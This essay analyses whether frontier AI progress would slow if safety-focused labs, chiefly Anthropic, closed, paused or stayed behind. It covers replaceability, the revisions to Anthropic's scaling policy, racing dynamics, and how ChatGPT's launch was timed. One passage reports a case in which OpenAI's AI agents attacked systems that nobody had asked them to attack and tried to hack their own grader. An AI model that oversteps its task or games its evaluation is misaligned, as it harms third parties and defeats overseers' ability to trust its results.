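# Would frontier AI progress slow if safety-focused labs stepped back?

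## What stepping back means and how a slowdown would be measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is one of a few companies at the frontier, meaning that they build the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its founders say they started it largely to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Critics answer that one more well-funded company at the frontier speeds up the whole field and brings the dangers closer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted part of this point in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argued that the world still faces less risk from AI with Anthropic than without it.

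The two statements are compatible. A company could make a technology arrive some months earlier and still leave the world safer, if it also led everyone to build more carefully. It could also speed up the technology and change little else.

A safety-focused lab is a frontier company whose founders say they set it up largely to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the clear example. The label could also cover DeepMind (2010, now part of Google) and OpenAI (2015), since worry about advanced AI also motivated founders of both. OpenAI's leaders still express this worry. On the day of Amodei's essay, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control over the future, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

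It matters how many labs count as safety-focused, because losing several could slow the field by more than the sum of losing each one alone. If only Anthropic disappeared, OpenAI and Google would carry on at roughly the same level, and the loss to the field might be small. The same is true if only OpenAI or only Google disappeared. But each loss is small only because the other two companies remain, so losing all three could still matter a lot. The labs face a related problem when they consider slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described US developers in July as converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, while no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

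### Four ways of stepping back

"Stepping back" covers at least four different events, and a person can consistently give a different answer about each.

In the first scenario, nobody founded Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, or they might have split up, leaving OpenAI with one fewer serious competitor for five years. Estimating the effect on progress means tracing these possibilities forward from 2021, including what investors would have done with the money they put into Anthropic.

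Closing Anthropic now would not undo any speedup Claude has already caused among rivals. The company's engineers would need new jobs, and its computing capacity would come onto the market. Someone could therefore believe both that founding Anthropic sped up the field and that closing it would speed up the field again.

A company that deliberately stayed behind the frontier would keep its staff, chips and customers, so rivals would gain no engineers. It would build only models that were no more capable than those a rival had already built. If Anthropic held Claude three months behind OpenAI's best model, it could still sell Claude and publish safety research, but OpenAI or Google would determine when each new advance came.

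The mildest version is a delay for a set time. Anthropic, for example, has postponed training its next model by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The effect depends heavily on how far behind the nearest rival is. If the rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay mostly gives it the lead, but if the rival is six months behind, frontier progress is delayed by the full six weeks.

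### Counting the rivals

Each of these is a counterfactual question about what would have happened, or would happen, if one thing were different and the rest followed from it. Most of the difficulty is in working out what would follow. If Claude had never existed, for example, engineers, investors and customers would all have done something else, so a picture of 2026 that only removes Claude would be wrong.

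Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the work that a person or company stops doing. If Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, and OpenAI spent the added revenue on the same research, Anthropic would be highly replaceable. The rival response is how much the remaining companies speed up or slow down when one company steps back. They might speed up by hiring its departing staff, or slow down because they face less competition. Net delay is how much later a given capability first arrives anywhere, after accounting for the rival response.

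For a single capability and a single rival the arithmetic is short. Let *A* be the date at which Anthropic would reach the capability and *R* the date at which the rival would. Stepping back moves Anthropic's date by *d* and the rival's by *r*, where a negative *r* means that the rival speeds up. Then:

net delay = min(*A* + *d*, *R* + *r*) − min(*A*, *R*)

In an invented example, Anthropic would reach a capability in month 10 and a rival would reach it in month 12, but Anthropic delays by six months. If the rival carries on as before, the capability arrives in month 12, a net delay of two months. If the rival slows down by a month, the net delay is three months. If it hires Anthropic's best people and gains three months, the capability arrives in month 9, a month earlier than if Anthropic had not delayed.

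If its rivals do not respond, a company can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead, and a company that is not in the lead cannot delay it at all. If Anthropic's lead has never been more than a few months, it could have moved the arrival of a capability by a year or more only by changing how fast its rivals work.

### Speed, dates and care

Three quantities get mixed up in this debate, and the easiest to observe is one company's speed. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). 爱范儿 added that most of the gain came from the company's own use of AI. The finding doesn't show when other developers would have reached the same capabilities.

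A company that works at a slower pace does not always reach a given capability later. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that delayed at least one company, OpenAI, by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might bring progress as quickly as a sprint, or even more quickly. This is a conjecture about setbacks that caution would have avoided, but it is a reason not to treat a company's spending or working hours as a measure of progress.

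Net delay measures when a capability first arrives anywhere. It does not measure how careful the first developer is, including how thoroughly it tests the model, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Because the arrival date and the developer's care can move in opposite directions, a slower world could be safer or more dangerous.

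The argument that slower progress is safer depends on people being able to use the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the November one, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. He thought the same proposal made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or about agents acting in the world. If he is right, a month gained in 2026 is more useful than a month gained in 2022, and speeding up the field early on did less harm than speeding it up now. I would not rely too heavily on that conclusion, because he also wants time for public deliberation, and a legislature does not need a capable model to start work.

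The argument that stepping back would make AI more dangerous depends on which developer reaches a given capability first. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a unilateral or badly coordinated slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, the newspaper Dawn reported. In the invented example above, stepping back delayed progress by two months but let a rival get there first. If the rival tests its models half as well, the delay may not be worth the added risk. People who agree on every date can still disagree about the danger, since there is no agreed way to weigh months of delay against less careful development.

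### How close the developers are

A slowdown should be measured against the size of the leads between developers. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is an interested party, though well placed to know, and outside measurements of the Chinese gap are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

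The newest figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, had estimated the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months.

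Both of Raschka's gaps start with a Claude model. Excluding Anthropic would shorten them, because a later model from another company would mark the start. The gaps are also between public releases, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measures give a different impression. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a difference in scores doesn't show how many months ahead the leader is, and even a long lead will look small on tests that most good models pass.

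Even a correct figure in months tells us only how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level while all labs are still advancing and the follower can learn from the leader's example. It is harder to know how long the follower would need to go further alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. To the extent that a follower depends on the leader in this way, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and the net delay exceeds the lead.

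Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, supports the same conclusion. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If only Anthropic stepped back, the companies next in line would be American and have plenty of compute. The next in line would have far less if every leading US lab stepped back, so the measured capability gap of a few months would understate the delay.

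### Anthropic's account of its own usefulness

Amodei's case for building frontier AI assumes that many actors can build it, so the size of the risk depends on how they do it. He argues that a careful company can make others more careful, which he calls the race to the top. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match them, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

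Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

The mechanism is plausible and easy to carry out, but the essay's story is weak evidence for it because it names neither the practice nor the rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but thinks candidates may cite the practice to seem a good cultural fit, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws others into both.

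The race to the top is a reason to found Anthropic and keep it open, because a company must exist to hire people away from its competitors. It is a much weaker argument against stepping back from the lead. Amodei says in a footnote that a company that is not leading still has an effect on its competitors, but a less powerful one, and Mowshowitz cites this to argue that Anthropic could pursue the same strategy from second place.

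Amodei also argued for building AI at all, writing in September that not building it either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. These two outcomes depend on opposite assumptions about replaceability, because humanity goes without the benefits only if nobody else builds the systems, and authoritarian powers get ahead only if they build them.

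## The argument that others would fill the gap

Most defences of Anthropic's place at the frontier assume that it is highly replaceable, so that other companies would build much the same systems without it. The argument has three premises:

1. Other developers are close behind.
2. The staff, compute, capital and customers that one lab gives up would pass to them.
3. They would be less careful.

If all three are true, progress barely slows when a safety-focused lab steps back, and a less careful company takes the lead. But either of these can happen without the other. If OpenAI is as careful as Anthropic, it could take Anthropic's place entirely without making the world more dangerous. If it is less careful but needs two years to catch up, other people have two years to prepare.

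### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more capable. In the first version, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model reached a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to this commitment grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

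Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

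Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change partly on the grounds of honesty inside the company. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky also argued that no company could yet implement some of the strongest security measures.

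Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the harder requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because others pose the risk anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors'. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

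The policy still calls for a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or one from a period when automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Elsewhere, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

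The commitment about a lead makes sense, because a company acting alone can delay the frontier only if it is ahead. But Anthropic's two commitments don't include a delay in what may be the most likely case, in which several companies reach the threshold within a few months of one another and at least one of them has poor safeguards.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old pledge was binding. Karnofsky called the pledges "implied", but Williams and Freund note that others think they were stronger. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that others will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic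 as the excuse. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's Chris Painter praised the new reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company rationalises one small step after another.

Anthropic made the argument again in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI models building more capable successors, which then do the same). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They expected Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

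### Whether staff, chips, money and customers would move

There is good evidence that rivals are close. Amodei himself says the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another. It is harder to say whether rivals would also acquire the inputs Anthropic gave up, and the answer differs for each one.

The best evidence about staff comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. The move never happened because the board gave way and Altman returned, but nearly the whole staff of a frontier lab had been ready to leave together for another company.

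Anthropic's staff might not move so easily. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and held broad rights to its technology, so OpenAI's engineers could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft, while engineers who went from Anthropic to OpenAI would have to learn a different company's systems. The OpenAI employees also wanted to continue the same project under the same leader. People who joined Anthropic because of its caution might refuse to work for a company they consider less careful, particularly if Anthropic had closed because it thought the work too dangerous.

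Staff also account for less of a lab's productivity than they did in 2023. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If Anthropic closed and withdrew its models, engineers who moved to a rival would depend on whatever models that rival had built.

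Other developers could readily take over the computing capacity that a safety-focused lab gave up. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, which would look for new customers. Google, a direct competitor, could also use its share to train its own Gemini models. Frontier developers already trade capacity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has reportedly sold a large part of its compute to Anthropic. A new customer might need time to adapt its software to a different kind of chip, but if compute is as scarce as the labs say, little of the capacity would stay idle for long.

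Most of these chips would probably stay with American companies, which already have far more compute than their Chinese competitors. Closing Anthropic would therefore help OpenAI and Google much more than it would help a Chinese lab. The transfer would also matter more in the future. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems built their own successors, the pace of progress would depend entirely on compute and how efficiently developers used it.

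Capital is less likely to go straight to a rival. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That money now belongs to the company. If Anthropic closed, whatever remained after it paid its debts would go to shareholders, who could invest it in Google or in a company outside AI.

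A short delay does not seem to drive investors away. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it would postpone training its next model. One rise in the share price is weak evidence, and the company kept selling its existing products throughout. Investors might react differently to an open-ended halt.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of how a customer can respond when a lab refuses its terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which used Claude, pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Engadget reported that a defence official told Axios "we need them and we need them now" and said the problem was how good Anthropic's models were. The administration then told federal agencies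 to stop using Claude, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

A customer that had called Anthropic's models indispensable quickly found another supplier in OpenAI. But the contract did not replace Anthropic's research, because OpenAI sold models it already had and gained none of Anthropic's engineers or ideas. The added revenue could pay for research later, but that would replace Anthropic's work more slowly and less fully. The dispute also did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm, given the record share sale nine months later.

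### Whether the next leader would be less careful

Anthropic can point to times when its caution cost it money. Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He was defending his company at the time, but a four-month delay is a real sacrifice when rivals are only a few months behind.

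The nearest competitors also take some care over safety, however. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks. OpenAI also scrapped a model, Astra 6.1, in September. Companies can easily rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic's own revision showed. Even so, Anthropic cites these frameworks as a success of its "race to the top", and the more that race has improved rivals' safety practices, the less the world loses if one of them takes the lead.

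The record of accidents is also mixed. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He warned against treating it as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The lower severity is weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful, since luck and the kind of task also affect how much damage an agent does.

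The RSP's phrase about the weakest protections therefore overstates the danger of a pause by Anthropic alone. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the most capable remaining company, probably OpenAI or Google, would set the pace. Developers with much weaker safeguards could take the lead only if they overtook those two or if those two also paused. The premise that rivals are close and the premise that they are careless are easiest to defend for different companies, because the rivals closest to Anthropic also seem to be the most like it in their safety practices.

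### Whether followers could lead

Some critics doubt that the remaining companies could keep up the pace, because they think a few teams find the new directions and everyone else follows. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. Other developers had tried similar methods, but they invested heavily in them only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Without the teams that make such demonstrations, the critics argue, the rest of the industry would spend years searching for promising directions.

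Defenders of the replaceability argument reply that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the patent office on the same day in 1876. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1 came out. Favaro and Clark write that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A well-funded follower can do that, and AI models now do much of the work.

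DeepSeek's example supports both sides, because it moved quickly but had o1 to learn from. Critics answer the telephone example by comparing frontier AI to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money and determined leadership in one place. By that comparison, their objection is weak if only Anthropic pauses, since OpenAI and Google are also leaders and have the same talent, money and determination. It is much stronger if all three companies stop, because the remaining companies would lose the examples they copy.

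Another objection is that a race with fewer competitors may be safer. If three equal companies are racing, each has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system, so its spending on safety has a one-in-three chance of mattering. If one steps back, that chance rises to one in two, which gives each remaining company 50% more reason to invest in safety. The two also need only one agreement between them, whereas three companies would need every pair to trust each other.

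Counting the other developers shrinks the benefit. If seven companies can build frontier systems and one leaves, each remaining company's chance rises from one in seven to one in six, an increase of about 17%. Favaro and Clark say that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Removing one American company solves neither problem, and it might remove the company most willing to propose an agreement.

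### A halt as a signal

A lone pause could also change what rivals and governments do, even if it hardly delayed the technology, because a company that gives up revenue is easier to believe than one that only issues a warning. Williams and Freund think a pause under the old RSP would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted collective action. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway.

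In the most developed version of this proposal, Anthropic would stop all capabilities research for three months, move its resources to safety and let outsiders check that it had done so. It would then ask the other labs to join. OpenAI and Google would come under heavy pressure to follow, and three months would be too short for developers further behind to catch up by much. Supporters point to what happened after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, when the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. The model's hacking ability may have alarmed officials by itself, but supporters think withholding it made the warning more convincing.

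The reply is that a company needs evidence before it halts development as a warning. In February, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high. A company that halted under such uncertainty could look deluded, its rivals could find it easier to raise money and recruit, and people might ignore its next warning. On this view, a halt works as a warning only once, so Anthropic should wait until the evidence can persuade people who do not already agree.

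This reply was stronger in February than it is now. Anthropic complained then that safety had won little support in Washington. In September Amodei committed the company, alone, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. By the time he published his November essay, a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry, and the US government had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This sequence is what the signalling argument predicts, though the White House had its own reasons to act after a summer of accidents. A lab also gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by halting, so rivals could copy that step more willingly.

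The signal could also be reversible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. His plan goes beyond one company, but Anthropic could put the same condition on its own pause by announcing in advance what would end it.

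### An argument that every lab can make

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that anyone can use this reasoning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), he writes that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because no one else will deploy it morally. "I reject these arguments," he adds, because he thinks none of the companies, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build AI safely.

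The argument could be true for one lab even though every lab can make it, since one company may be more careful than the rest. But a company's belief that it is the most careful is poor evidence, because its rivals believe the same about themselves and at most one can be right. Reasoning about one company at a time can also mislead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each truthfully say that leaving alone would change little, and so all three continue.

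Bengio asks employees to leave, which raises the same question about who would replace them. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. A lab could also fill an empty post with someone less worried about safety. Against that, he quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic and described colleagues so convinced the race was inevitable that they kept quiet and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

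Bengio's proposal also avoids the usual problem with departing staff, which is that they take their skills to another powerful company, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. He wants researchers to leave the frontier for places such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting for his own organisation, but if researchers followed his advice, rivals would gain nothing from their leaving, and the frontier labs would have to compete for a smaller pool of experienced researchers.

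### Where the argument holds

The replaceability argument is strongest as a case against closing Anthropic now. Other companies would almost certainly use its chips, many of its engineers would probably join competitors, and its customers would buy from those competitors. Progress might slow very little, and could speed up if the competitors used the resources better. Whether the world would be more dangerous depends on how much less careful OpenAI and Google are, and the evidence for a large difference is weak.

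If Anthropic deliberately stayed behind the frontier, or delayed for a set time, rivals would gain some customers at most. Frontier progress would still slow only slightly, because rivals are close, not because they had inherited its staff or chips. The warning that engineers and compute would flow to competitors applies to a closure, not to a six-week delay.

If Anthropic had never been founded, some of its founders might well have stayed at OpenAI, so the premise about staff is plausible in that case too. But the Pentagon's change of supplier in 2026 is not evidence of where investors would have put their money in 2021, or of how fast OpenAI would have moved without a competitor like Anthropic. The argument is weakest for a joint halt by all the leading American labs, because the remaining developers would be further behind, have less compute and have nobody to copy.

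## The argument that safety-focused labs speed up the field

The replaceability argument rests on the assumption that other companies would move just as fast without safety-focused labs. Critics think OpenAI and Google work as fast as they do partly because Anthropic exists, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. A lab could speed up the field by bringing people into AI work, raising money, attracting attention, selling products, or adding competition. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

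### Talent

The critics' case starts with work that Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. In 2017 Dario Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay there, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that models become more intelligent as they grow. The essay pushed OpenAI's research towards large language models, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, which summarises Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic. Amodei later co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, more compute and more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Any developer who read the paper could estimate how much its own models would improve if it spent more on them.

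Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips still counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release to leave time to make it safe. OpenAI began offering outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Researchers at Google and Meta then pressed their managers for resources to build similar models, without much success, while DeepMind did shift resources toward building them. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's group responsible for most of that.

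But others at OpenAI wanted the same thing. Alec Radford had built the first GPT, Ilya Sutskever was eager to scale it up, and Altman was looking for the biggest bet available. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built large models, but later. Google would have been less likely to do so first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, but its leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

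So the group probably sped up the development of language models. But it did this work at OpenAI, so the work is better evidence about safety-minded researchers, or about OpenAI as a safety-focused lab, than about Anthropic.

Critics also charge that the same people then started another strong competitor. When seven of them left in December 2020, OpenAI lost several of the researchers who had made GPT-3 work, which may have slowed it for a while. OpenAI probably could not have kept the team together, since Amodei had become convinced that he would not stay to build GPT-4, 龙 writes. Instead of founding Anthropic, the group could realistically have joined Google, started some other company or left frontier AI work altogether, and only the last would clearly have slowed the field.

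An early Anthropic employee rejects many of the critics' factual claims. Other defenders accept that GPT-3 brought advanced AI closer, but they think this was good and that it was better to have GPT-3 and GPT-4 early than late. Their argument, known as hardware overhang, is that chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If language models had been discovered later, developers would have had far more computing power available, and progress would have been more sudden. In their view, starting early gives people more years with weak models before dangerous ones arrive.

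The critics answer that the race caused much of the growth in chips. Nvidia expanded production because AI companies were buying, and without GPT-3 and ChatGPT many of those chips would not exist. Their point makes the overhang smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because chips were also improving for other customers. The value of the extra years is also uncertain. If Amodei is right that researchers couldn't learn much even from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, researchers learned even less from GPT-3.

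Another defence is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who don't worry will. Some defenders would not accept that in exchange for a small delay. They may be right, but this argument is about safety and does not rebut the critics' claim about speed.

### Capital

Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2023, news broke that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of about 10% (AIPressRoom). Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public and hoped to use the money to outpace each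 other.

Anthropic's revenue figure includes everything its customers pay, even the part it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Even so, Anthropic plainly has the money to compete at the frontier. The argument that it speeds up the field depends on whether another company would have had that money instead.

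One investor in Anthropic's first funding round says the founders would have had no trouble raising the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. This is plausible for 2021, but it shows only that those investors were replaceable. If the founders had not wanted to start a company, the investors would have needed another team able to train a frontier model, and there were very few.

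Critics say that even later start-ups, such as xAI and Inflection, were founded only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified competition. The counterargument is that ChatGPT would have prompted them anyway. The dates support this in xAI's case. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, the month Anthropic first released Claude, so he can't have been reacting to Claude's success, but he had good reason to react to ChatGPT. By July 2025, a little over two years later, xAI had released what was briefly the most capable model available.

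Inflection's experience suggests that building another OpenAI takes a lasting team as well as money. It raised more than a billion dollars, but in 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff, and it stopped competing to build frontier models.

The large investors also had particular reasons to back Anthropic. Google already had its own researchers and could have spent the $300 million it invested in Anthropic on them. Amazon competes with Microsoft in renting out computing capacity, and Microsoft could offer OpenAI's models, so without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have backed another developer or spent more on its own models. Most of the money Anthropic raised after ChatGPT would therefore probably have gone into AI anyway. Its earlier funding was more likely to add to total AI investment, because few investors would pay for a new frontier lab before ChatGPT.

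### Publicity

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company then had roughly 50 employees and that Amodei had never seen so powerful a chatbot. Amodei kept it for internal safety research. In February 2026 he said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

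Some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" while the co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a similar project, a chat interface. At one point managers considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) attributes the order to four people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, a longer text of the same report, gives the March plan.

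These people spoke anonymously, more than three years later, while both companies were preparing to sell shares. But soon after the launch, one observer had suggested that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though he gave the idea only about a 30% chance. The story also fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025): "None of us were that enamored by it." A company that thought so little of its product had no obvious reason to rush it out, and fear of a rival would explain the rush. OpenAI may also have wanted to see how people used a chatbot before it launched GPT-4. The rumours probably did affect the timing, but March was only a date that managers had once considered, so Altman did not abandon a set schedule.

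Google's managers treated ChatGPT's success as a "code red". They launched Bard in March 2023 and merged the company's two main AI groups into Google DeepMind to build the Gemini models. OpenAI's release probably pushed others to deploy, according to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, in which its managing director, Sarah Myers West, calls the competition "a race to the bottom". *ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023) described an "arms race" among the large technology companies a year after ChatGPT's launch. Meta committed to generative AI after staying out, and Chinese companies and investors began funding very large models once they saw a market.

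Amodei was therefore right that a good chatbot could start an arms race, but withholding Claude may only have postponed it. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the boom might have begun three or four months sooner. If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release ChatGPT, three and a half months later than it did. If those dates are right, withholding Claude cancelled about half of the speedup that Anthropic's existence would otherwise have caused. This assumes that a chatbot from an unknown start-up would have been as popular as ChatGPT, which is far from certain.

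Releasing a chatbot puts a lot of pressure on rival labs, so holding one back works best if nobody else knows about it. Anthropic only partly avoided that pressure when it held its chatbot back, because OpenAI heard enough about it to hurry, and Anthropic still gave up the customers a release would have brought.

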